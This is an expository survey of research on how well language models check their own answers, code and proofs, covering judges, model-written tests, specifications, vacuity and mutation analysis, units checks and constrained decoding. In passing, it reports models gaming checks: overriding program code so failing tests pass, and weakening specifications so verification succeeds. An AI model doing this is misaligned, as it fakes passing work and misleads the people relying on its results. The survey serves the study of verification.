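In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested whether a model can pick out a right answer from several of its own. GPT-5.4-mini answered 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times each. At least one of the eight answers was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right answer on only 36 (41.9%). The gap is 12.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 21 points. Its size is what matters, because the gap can't be negative when the model can only pick from answers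 it has produced.

Jain's other findings rest on less evidence. Jain reports that the gap widens as models become more capable, but the study covers only two model families. Jain also reports that a stronger outside judge raised accuracy by 3.5 points (three problems) and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Even if the stronger judge gained three problems and lost none, chance alone would make all three changes go the same way one time in four.

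How a model chooses among its own answers also matters. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that comparing answers directly was important for self-verification. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), models compared their own eight answers in pairs. This worked better than a majority vote on hard benchmarks, such as the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but the vote remained competitive on AIME, where the models were already very accurate. Comparison may help because two answers that disagree show where to look for an error.

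Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, worked out how good a judge must be before it should overrule a majority vote. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each problem four times, and a judge examined the answers when they disagreed. When each small model judged its own answers, accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with the vote on GSM8K and 2.3 points lower on MATH-500. When gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, was the judge under the same prompt and rules, accuracy was 5.0 points higher than with the vote on GSM8K and 5.9 points higher on MATH-500. The larger model had helped to vet half of the problems, but its advantage was similar on the other half.

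The calculation divides the share of right answers that the judge accepts by the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is (1 − f)/(1 − d) in the notation of the previous section. On a development set from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of 3.5 to 1. An answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time, or odds of about 1 to 9.3. For the judge's approval to justify choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer, the ratio must exceed 3.5 × 9.3, or a little over 32. The ratio was 1.6 for the small models' verdicts on their own answers and 47.5 for the larger model's verdicts.

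The most favourable results come from *agents*, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as typing commands and reading the output. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They reconstructed each agent's first complete solution, tested it with the official evaluator, and compared the result with that of the agent's own checks.

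The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed about 90% of the right ones. A solution that passed had only a 51.5% chance of being right. The formula from the previous section gives about this figure if 31% of first solutions are right. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. This is a large improvement on the 2023 results, but the agents weren't checking their work unaided, because they could run their solutions and see the results.

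An agent can run its solution and still miss an error in it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 engineering programs that agents had submitted and that then failed an independent evaluation. Some agents hadn't tested relevant shapes, loads or outputs. In 11 cases, the assertions were too loose to detect a meaningful numerical error.

### Judging proofs by other authors

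Strong models judge other authors' work fairly well. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs that language models had written for olympiad-level problems and human experts had graded. The models were scored by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that ignored the proofs would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A score of 87.7% means that the share of flawed proofs rejected was about 75 percentage points higher than the share of correct proofs rejected.

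On the same measure, the agents that Luo and colleagues studied would score about 76% on their own work. The tasks and models differ too much for this comparison to show that judging others' work is easier than judging one's own. A fair test would give one model both its own errors and another model's errors on the same problems.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. A prompt that required strict step-by-step grading made the models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues then had a coding agent search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find errors, and it found 12, each for a different kind of scrutiny. With at least one of these prompts, the model found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. Some of the prompts also caused many false alarms, on up to 37.3% of correct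 proofs. The researchers therefore assembled a different set of prompts, using 12 calls per proof and accepting the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

### Three reasons for missing an error

A model can miss an error when reviewing its own output for three reasons. It may lack the knowledge needed to recognise the error, it may have that knowledge but not use it, or the same misconception may produce both the wrong answer and the judgement that it is correct.

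**Missing knowledge.** Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell a true version from a false one. The models learned to recognise facts before they could state them, and self-verification is most useful between those two points. Before then, a model can do neither, so reviewing its answer won't help. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When the researchers changed a fact and continued training, models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

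Models can miss errors that they have the knowledge to find. The clearest case is Tsui's blind spot, in which a model fails to correct an error in its own output but corrects the same error when a user makes it. Naik and colleagues' prompts are further evidence, because they added no mathematics but led the model to errors it had missed. A separate request to check can have a similar effect. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave tax problems that contained contradictions to several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet. When asked to solve the problems, GPT-5.2 declined to answer in 7.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet in 43.2%. With a separate request to judge consistency, the figures rose to 70.7% and 78.4%.

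*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found an internal signal that predicts which errors a model can correct. This signal is distinct from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which are a poor guide to errors because they favoured the wrong answer in the first place.

A model can miss its own error because it misinterprets the problem the same way when checking as when solving. In one problem from Agrawal and colleagues, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn beyond the fourth. A small model copied this condition correctly while checking its work, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. In 83% of 41 such checks, the model discussed the crucial condition but approved a solution that misused it. Pointing out the condition would probably not have helped, because the model had already read it and misinterpreted it.

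Reasoning reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and sampled eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to agree. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability that they agreed rose from 38% to 51%. The problems a reasoning model gets wrong are presumably harder, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both versions got wrong at least twice, and the result held. A model that checks its answer by solving the problem again will therefore often reach the same wrong answer, and the check will appear to confirm it.

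It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. The 4.3% to 10.8% of natural errors that models caught when Tsui presented the errors as someone else's must have been cases of unused knowledge. The remaining errors could have any of the three causes, since models might have caught some of them with a different prompt.

The remedy depends on why the model misses its errors. If it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt can bring that knowledge out. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training can improve self-judgment. If the model lacks the knowledge, it has to get it from further training or an outside source. If the same misconception affects both the answer and the check, the answer needs a judge without that misconception, such as a stronger model or a program that computes whether energy is conserved. But if the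 model writes that program itself, it can build the same misconception into the check.

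## Who writes the checks, and how often they are wrong

Experts can write a library of checks in advance, a program can fill in a template for each problem, or the model can write the checks itself. A library is dependable but tests only a few properties. A model can write a check for almost anything for a few cents or dollars, but many of its checks are wrong.

### Libraries, templates and checks made to order

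Fuzzers are programs that generate huge numbers of inputs and look for failures. Experts have built them for compilers and databases. Their checks are simple because each check has to suit every input. The compiler fuzzers MetaMut and GrayC look only for crashes. The database fuzzer SQLancer has one additional check, that a query returns the same rows as its parts combined.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared tools such as MetaMut with tests that a language model wrote. In 12 hours, MetaMut found 23 crashes in two compilers and the model's tests found four, with none in common. The researchers also reported that in a wider search, the model's tests revealed 180 bugs, 156 of which were wrong results that a check for crashes would have missed.

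Expert checks on what one particular program should do take much more work to write. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed four person-years to verify the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services. VeriFast, a tool that proves properties of C programs, required 34 more lines of annotation to verify even a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a list.

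A template holds a general law, such as conservation of energy, with blanks for the quantities in a particular problem. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent only about half a cent per problem to fill in the blanks, using a library of 147 physics laws. However, they took the laws from reference solutions and also used each problem's solution to decide which laws to test. A template fails when the library has no suitable law, or when the program picks a law that doesn't apply. For example, a program that applies conservation of mechanical energy to a box sliding to a halt on a rough floor will flag every correct answer as wrong.

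A model can write a check without a library or a reference solution. Naziri and colleagues paid about $2.20 for Claude Opus 5 to write the tests for one program feature, and about four cents or less for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, to do so. The risk is that the check itself is wrong and flags correct outputs or passes incorrect ones.

### How often model-written checks are wrong

In *DeCon*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models write assertions for the HumanEval programming problems. Each assertion gave one input and the output a correct program should return. Of these assertions, 62.4% were incorrect: 54.1% failed when the researchers ran them on the reference solution, and 8.3% did not run at all.

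DeCon is a method for removing the wrong assertions. It relies on postconditions, which have to hold for every input, and has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 reads the problem and writes several candidate postconditions.
2. The software tests each candidate on the worked examples in the problem description, of which there are about three per problem. It discards any candidate that an example violates.
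3. The software tests each assertion against the remaining postconditions and discards any assertion that violates one.

The second step is necessary because the postconditions are often wrong too. Of the 671 different postconditions GPT-4 wrote, 275 were incorrect, and the worked examples eliminated 194 of those. The table shows the results with GPT-4's postconditions, counting each distinct assertion once and excluding those that did not run.

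| Model that wrote the assertions | Right before filtering | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 34% | 71% | 7% | 62% |
| InCoder | 19% | 76% | 10% | 48% |
| Codex | 50% | 61% | 6% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 67% | 4% | 81% |

The filter therefore has a detection power of 0.61 to 0.76. (The abstract gives 64% as the share of incorrect assertions detected, but that figure is the average share of the remaining assertions that are correct.) Filtering barely reduces the assertions' ability to expose bugs. On a version of HumanEval with a bug planted in every program, the assertions exposed the bug in an average of 140 of the 164 programs before filtering and 139 afterward. Without the second step, the average would have fallen to 104.

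All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so 62.4% is a poor estimate for current ones. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40–50% of the unit tests newer models generated were usable. When a test failed to compile or run, a model sometimes wrote new classes to override parts of the program instead of correcting the test. If the test then passes, it has not checked the code that was replaced.

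The most recent study, by Naziri and colleagues (October 2026), covers ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries (JAX and PyTorch), databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB), system software (OpenSSH and the job scheduler cronie), compilers (GCC and Clang), and engines that run language models (vLLM and SGLang). Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash each wrote property-based tests for 30 features of every program, using two tools. Proptest-AI gave the model only the documentation, and the model never ran its tests. Agentic-PBT let the model read the program's code, run the tests it had written, and revise any whose failure it judged to be a false alarm.

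Opus 5 produced 6,853 valid tests with Proptest-AI and 2,352 with Agentic-PBT, where "valid" means only that the test runs. GLM-5.3-Flash produced 5,479 and 1,633, respectively. To check how often a failed test revealed a real fault in the program, the researchers drew 30 distinct failures at random from the tests each tool generated with Opus 5. Nine from Agentic-PBT (30%) and four from Proptest-AI (13%) revealed real faults. The samples are too small to show that Agentic-PBT did better, but with either tool most failures were false alarms.

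These programs are mature, so most of their features work, and a correct test of a working feature never fails. The failures therefore come disproportionately from incorrect tests. The figures don't show that most of the tests were wrong, and they can't be compared directly with DeCon's 62.4%.

After further filtering, the tests found many real bugs. Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 tested 742 features. Another agent discarded the failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the rest are pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones, or about one for every 11 features. The rate ranged from 2 per 100 features in the databases, where most reports are pending, to 18 per 100 in system software.

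One of these bugs was in an ArangoDB function that replaces one piece of text with another. The model's test compared the function's results with those of Python's own replacement function. Given an empty text, the database returned "null" and a warning instead of an empty text. The manual describes what the function should do. This was typical, since documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests. A model writing a check for a new problem, however, often has only a short description to work from.

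### When the model writes the specification too

A *specification* is a set of preconditions and postconditions that describe what a program must do. If a model writes one in a formal language, a program called a verifier can use Hoare-style reasoning to try to prove that the code satisfies it on every input. A proof is much stronger evidence than a passed test, but it only shows that the code matches the specification.

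In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, write specifications for code. They wrote 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the model received a plain-language description, wrote a specification, and then wrote code to satisfy it. The researchers had their own list of required conditions for each problem, which the models never saw. A logic solver checked whether the model's postconditions implied the required ones, and whether its preconditions excluded any input the program should accept.

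On average, the verifier accepted 71% of the programs, but only about 44% were both accepted and backed by a complete specification. More than a third of the accepted programs therefore had incomplete specifications. In one Python problem, the function had to return x if a flag was true and y if it was false. Claude Sonnet 5's specification covered only the first case, so a program that always returned x would have satisfied it.

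When the researchers supplied a complete specification, the verifier accepted 87% of the programs. When the models wrote their own, 44% of the programs were accepted and had a complete specification. That is the fair comparison, because a program that satisfies an incomplete specification has met a lower standard. With Kimi-K2.7-Code on Rust, the verifier accepted 91 of 100 programs with the researchers' specifications and 91 of 100 with the model's own, but only 57 of the latter 91 had a complete specification. The models' mistakes don't account for the whole gap, since the researchers' specifications also settle details that the descriptions leave open.

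Qian and colleagues also asked the models to list every separate requirement before writing the specification. The specifications then covered 78% of the required conditions on average, up from 72%. But stricter specifications are harder to prove, and the verifier accepted 66% of programs, down from 71%. The share that passed both tests hardly changed, at about 46%.

Fan and colleagues found a similar gap with VeriFast, which also proves that a program uses memory safely. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 303 C functions in three versions. The first described the function's behaviour in ordinary language, the second gave formal preconditions and postconditions, and the third added the conditions about memory and number ranges that the proof would need. The models had to supply the rest. VeriFast accepted 24.6% of the functions in the first version, 29.5% in the second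 and 39.9% in the third, or 31.4% overall.

The models also sometimes made the task easier by weakening the specification. They did this in 114 (13%) of the 909 specifications they wrote from ordinary-language descriptions, but in only 2 of the 1,818 they wrote from formal conditions.

A rejection by VeriFast is weak evidence of whether the code is right. The researchers repaired 354 of the failed outputs by hand and classified the 1,652 errors they found. Only 6% were logical errors, such as a loop invariant that was too weak. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and 71% were places where the model had not given the verifier the guidance it needed, such as an instruction to unfold a definition. With a method this demanding, many failures are false alarms about the program, even though the verifier made no mistake.

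### Checks that pass almost anything

Some checks that models write are correct but nearly worthless. On 15 HumanEval problems, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct postcondition and GPT-4 did not. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's successes included conditions such as "the result is true or false" and "the result is YES or NO", which a program that guessed would satisfy. Scoring models by how many of their checks are correct therefore gives them credit for vacuous ones.

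Chip designers have long had to deal with checks that pass without testing anything, because many of their assertions have the form "if A happens, then B must follow". For example, whenever a device sends a request, it must get a reply within two clock cycles. If the device never sends a request, the assertion is trivially true. *Vacuity analysis* checks whether A can occur at all. If it can't, the verification tool reports the pass as vacuous.

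Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, applied this analysis to two systems in which language models write assertions for chips. On two designs, between 22% and 33% of the assertions were vacuous, often because the model had used a signal name that appeared in the written specification but not in the design, so the condition never became true. The usual quality measure, which estimates how much of the design the assertions cover, was still high in the same four cases, between 70% and 86%. Mali and Karfa attribute these high values mainly to the vacuous assertions.

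Checks on written answers can be vacuous in the same way. A units check that begins "if the answer states a unit" passes every answer that leaves the unit out.

*Mutation testing* catches weak conditions that vacuity analysis misses, such as "the result is YES or NO", which applies every time but excludes very little. The tester plants small faults in a correct program, one at a time, and counts how many the check catches. Hughes did this by hand with the eight bugs in his search trees.

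Suppose a tester plants three faults, each in a separate copy of Hoare's program for dividing x by y, with quotient q and remainder r. The first makes the loop run while y < r instead of y ≤ r, the second starts the quotient at 1 instead of 0, and the third adds 2 to the quotient on each pass instead of 1. The tester then runs each copy on 17 ÷ 5 and 5 ÷ 5.

| Assertion at the end | Loop stops too early | Quotient starts at 1 | Quotient grows by 2 | Faults caught |
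|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = r + y × q | missed | caught | caught | 2 of 3 |
| r < y | caught | missed | missed | 1 of 3 |
| q ≥ 0 | missed | missed | missed | 0 of 3 |

The last assertion is true of every correct division of positive numbers, but it catches no faults, so the tester can drop it. The other two are both worth keeping because each catches a fault the other misses. The inputs also matter, since no assertion would catch the first fault if 17 ÷ 5 were the only input. AssertCoder, another system that Mali and Karfa review, automates this process for chip designs. It removes assertions that catch no planted faults and uses the overall share of faults caught to decide whether the model should write new assertions.

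A mutation score estimates detection power but has two weaknesses. An assertion that always fails would catch every planted fault, so the tester must also run each check on correct outputs to measure its false alarm rate. The planted faults may also be easier to catch than a model's real errors. Iyengar's comparison of models suggests that this risk applies especially to strong models.

### When the check repeats the misreading

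Suppose a user asks for a program that removes every number that occurs more than once in a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it should return [1, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice. A model might think that the user wants to remove only the extra copies, and write this:

```
def remove_repeated(numbers):
    out = []
    for x in numbers:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    assert len(out) == len(set(out))   # no repeats left
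    assert set(out) == set(numbers)    # nothing lost
    return out
```

The program returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. The first assertion passes because no number appears twice, and the second passes because every number in the input is still there. Both will pass whatever list the program is given, so more tests won't reveal the error. If another program returned the right answer, [1, 3, 4], the second assertion, which the model based on its misreading, would reject it because the 2 is missing.

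Neither vacuity analysis nor mutation testing would reveal this. The assertions apply to every list, and they would catch many planted faults, such as a missing "if" line. Mutation testing starts from a program the tester believes is correct, and here that belief is wrong. A worked example from the user would expose the mistake, because the output [1, 3, 4] violates the second assertion. DeCon's filter would then discard that assertion.

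*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studies how often a model's tests miss faults in model-written code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for three standard sets of problems. The researchers kept the faulty programs that failed at most half of the reference tests, then had the models write tests for those programs. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it.

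Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Showing the model the code along with the description also lowered detection, by an average of 13 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to verify its tests afterwards, did not make up for the loss. Writing more tests did not make up for it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and verified its tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults.

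The tests the model wrote from the description alone detected more faults than those it wrote after seeing the code, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. The tests written after seeing the code must therefore often have used an input that exposed the fault but stated the wrong expected output, as would be expected if the model inferred the correct behaviour from the code. A new conversation removes that influence, but the model may still misread the description in the same way. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so the 75% that went undetected can't be used to estimate how often such misreadings occur.

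*Coding Triangle* (2025) also suggests that the main problem with model-written tests is their expected outputs. The models' programs scored up to 5% higher than on the true tests when the models chose the test inputs and a reference solution supplied the outputs, and up to 40% higher when the models supplied the outputs too. A model could fail a problem completely and still pass all of its own tests. But the programs did fail some self-written tests, so such tests still catch some errors.

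Hardware has the same problem. Mali and Karfa took a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers and changed the rule for carrying a digit. The correct rule carries a 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. The faulty rule ignores the carry from the previous column, so the circuit computes 3 + 1 as 0. A language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty design, and only five held on the correct one. The other nine would have raised false alarms on a working circuit. Mali and Karfa recommend that models write assertions from the specification and use the design only to look up signal names.

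## Running the checks outside the model

Once somebody has written a check, software has to apply it to the model's answer. If the answer is in prose, the software has to extract a claim, translate it into a form a computer can execute, run the checker and return a verdict, and errors can occur at every step.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, built a pipeline that checks the reasoning a model writes on its way to an answer. In their example, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie's birth year is 2005, he lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The pipeline handles one sentence of the model's reasoning as follows:

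1. *Extract.* It takes the sentence "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023".
2. *Translate.* A language model writes this as a formula, age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. It has to add the term "age", because the earlier formulas mention only a birth year.
3. *Run.* The logic solver Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the facts so far or contradicts them. It does neither, since nothing yet connects age with birth year. The language model then supplies a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Now the formula follows, because 2023 − 2005 = 18.
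4. *Return a verdict.* The sentence passes. It could also have contradicted the known facts, lacked support, or resisted translation.

Even in this example, Feng and colleagues slip when they write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the model had claimed "at most 15". An age of 14 satisfies both that claim and the premise, which sets only an upper limit, so the solver would report a lack of support instead. To get a contradiction, the translation also needs a lower limit, such as 17.

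The table shows the pipeline's results on three sets of questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. The last two columns can be calculated from the first three.

| Questions | Reasoning passed | Answer right, given a pass | Answer right overall | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45% | 94% | 76% | 44% | 89% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25% | 84% | 81% | 74% | 79% |
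| Tax law (SARA) | 15% | 87% | 80% | 83% | 90% |

On the biomedical questions, the pipeline flagged right answers almost as often as wrong ones, so a pass was weak evidence that an answer was right. Some of the right answers probably rested on faulty reasoning, and flagging those was correct. But many sentences fail only because people leave premises unstated. When the pipeline could not add premises, at most 3.3% of the reasoning passed on each of the three sets.

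A language model that is allowed to add premises can invent whatever makes the sentence pass, so Feng and colleagues had a second model judge the premises. It rated between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

Translation is the hardest step to check. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists typical mistakes, including swapped arguments, a reversed implication, "some" in place of "all", and a wrong number. A model may also leave out part of a statement, and some statements are too ambiguous for any single formula to be right, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out. A wrong translation may still run, which makes the error harder to notice than a failure to run, so *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) measures the two kinds of failure separately.

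The second kind is common in physics. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, examined input files that language models wrote for MOOSE, a simulation framework. Even with GPT-6 Sol, 68% of the files that ran encoded the wrong physics. Each component of a MOOSE file adds a known term to the equation, so the researchers' checker can reconstruct the equation from the file and compare it with the intended one without running the simulation. Somebody still has to state the intended equation, and if the model does, its misreading of the request can carry over into the code.

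The verdict can also hide a bad translation. Suppose the problem is whether any whole number is positive and less than 10, and the model translates only "positive". The solver answers yes to both versions. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that no score based only on the solver's verdict can separate two such translations. To catch such errors, *SymDiag* (2026) translates the same text twice and treats a large disagreement between the two translations as a sign that the translation, rather than the reasoning, has failed.

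Some systems pass an answer to a language model when a rule can't parse it. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, has fixed rules for checking units and limiting cases. When a rule fails to run reliably, a model decides instead, so the answers that are hardest to parse get the less dependable check.

### Drawing the units at random

A units checker usually stores a unit label beside each number. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses Pint, a Python library that works this way, to check single steps of scientific reasoning. The model must write each step in a fixed format with its inputs, operation, result and unit. The checker repeats the operation and compares the units, treating a joule as the same as a kg·m²/s². It also requires the number to agree to within one part in 100,000. This tolerance suits a computer's rounding errors, but it can cause false alarms when a model rounds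 its answers as people do. For example, the checker would reject "2.0 seconds" for the period of a one-metre pendulum because the formula gives 2.006.

Steve Byrnes's Python package *numericalunits* checks units without labels. It gives base units such as the metre and second random values, and derives every other unit from them. The user runs the calculation twice, with new random values each time. If the units are consistent, the random factors cancel and both runs give the same answer. The program below applies this to the inverted pendulum formula.

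```
import numericalunits as nu
from math import pi, sqrt

def period():
    nu.reset_units()               # new random units
    L = 1 * nu.m
    g = 9.81 * nu.m / nu.s**2
    T = 2 * pi * sqrt(g / L)       # the formula under test
    return T / nu.s                # T in seconds

assert abs(period() / period() - 1) < 1e-9
```

Suppose the first run draws scale factors of 3 for metres and 5 for seconds. The length becomes 3, and g becomes 9.81 × 3 / 5², or 1.177. The correct formula, 2π√(L/g), then gives 10.03, and dividing by 5 converts this back to 2.006 seconds. The table compares three formulas.

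| Formula | Metre = 3, second = 5 | Metre = 0.7, second = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g) | 2.006 | 2.006 | passes |
| 2π√(g/L) | 0.787 | 4.920 | fails |
| π√(L/g) | 1.003 | 1.003 | passes |

The inverted formula gives a frequency, so dividing it by the second leaves a factor of 1/second². The value of the second fell from 5 to 2 between the runs, so the answer grew by a factor of (5/2)², or 6.25.

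As in Freivalds' test, random numbers expose the error. But this test catches only inconsistent units, so π√(L/g) passes no matter how many times the user repeats it.

The random method works inside old programs and closed-source routines that don't track units, because each quantity is an ordinary number. However, a failure doesn't show where the error is. Byrnes doesn't count the radian as a unit, so the package misses a confusion between radians and pure numbers. It can also miss an inconsistent term that is too small to change the visible digits. Some numerical routines stop when an error falls below a fixed number, so their results can vary between runs and cause a false alarm even though the units are consistent.

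### Blocking tokens while the model writes

A checker can also act before the answer is complete. In *constrained decoding*, the software draws a token as usual, then tests whether the text with that token added could still become a valid output. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

Early versions enforced only grammar, such as matching brackets. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to types, the kinds of value that a program handles. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had stored a number in the variable `num` and had begun writing `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` requires text, but the model went on to pass it the number. With type checking, the software blocked that continuation, searched for operations that turn a number into text, found `.toString()`, and allowed the model to choose it.

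Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on short programming problems in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. Only about 6% of the errors that stopped programs from compiling were grammar errors, and the other 94% were type errors. When models wrote programs from a description, type checking removed 75% of compile errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, another set of short problems. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

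This comparison could not have shown any harm to working code. The type checker covered only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that compiled without it and regenerated only the failures. A program that doesn't compile fails all its tests, so replacing it can't lower the score.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program. Unconstrained models then wrote more working code in all but two comparisons, where the results were too close to show which did better. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems when unconstrained and 72.3% when the checker constrained its output.

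The main cause was false alarms. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model had written without constraints. One of these programs called a function, `isPalindrome`, and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. When the model wrote under constraint, the checker blocked the rest of the name after "is", so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

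With a checker that raised no false alarms, constrained decoding improved correctness instead. Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a checker to cover its whole grammar. Correctness improved by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Stronger models have less to gain because they already make fewer syntax errors.

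Blocking also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies seldom provide for their best models. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by completing the unfinished program with placeholders and running the ordinary compiler on it. If the compiler finds an error, the model gets the error message and starts again. The researchers tested seven models on two difficult tasks in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. On average, 66% of outputs failed to compile without feedback, 21% with feedback on finished files, and 13% when the models also got feedback while writing.

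Code that compiles can still be wrong. With this method, only 2.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's translations from C to Rust failed to compile, but 62.3% passed their tests, so more than a third compiled and still failed.

Blocking tokens can't prevent most such errors, because it works only when a token rules out every valid ending. A half-written physics solution can almost always still end correctly, if only because the model can correct itself in the next sentence, so no single token makes the solution violate conservation of energy. If only the final number is missing, a checker would already need the correct answer to block the wrong digits.

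Forcing the form of an answer can even hide an error. Suppose the software requires a pendulum's period to end in "s". A model that inverted the formula and got 19.7 per second must then write "19.7 s", so a units check on the final answer will pass whether or not the formula was right.

There is a partial exception when the intended meaning is already specified formally. When a model is rewriting a program, *ChopChop* (2025) can restrict its output to versions equivalent to the original. A question in ordinary language has no formal original to compare the output against.

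### Testing the translation on examples

In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling decide when to trust a translation of a problem into formal logic by testing it on simple cases, as a student might check an equation written for a word problem. They call the method *semantic self-verification*, although a solver does the checking.

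One of their problems, from an American law school admission test, concerns six technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders. One condition is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might mistranslate this as "there is some type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair". The method then proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes two concrete examples for the condition. One should be possible: Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions. The other should be impossible: both repair televisions.
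2. The model translates the examples into formulas too.
3. The solver Z3 tests each example together with the translated condition. It should find the first combination possible and the second impossible.

The mistranslation fails on the second example because it allows both women to repair televisions as long as there is some other type of machine, such as radios, that they don't both repair. The correct version applies to every type of machine and passes on both examples.

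The system repeats this for every condition and also rejects formulas that are trivially true. If all the tests pass, it returns the solver's answer and marks it as verified. Otherwise it may try to repair the translation or sample a new one. If nothing passes, it returns its best answer as unverified. The table shows the results with GPT-4. *Coverage* is the share of answers that the system marked as verified, and *precision* is the share of verified answers that were right.

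| Problems | All answers right | Coverage | Precision, original labels | Precision, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school test (AR-LSAT) | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Expert-written logic (FOLIO) | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Ordering objects (LogicalDeduction) | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Fictional characters (PrOntoQA) | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 100% |

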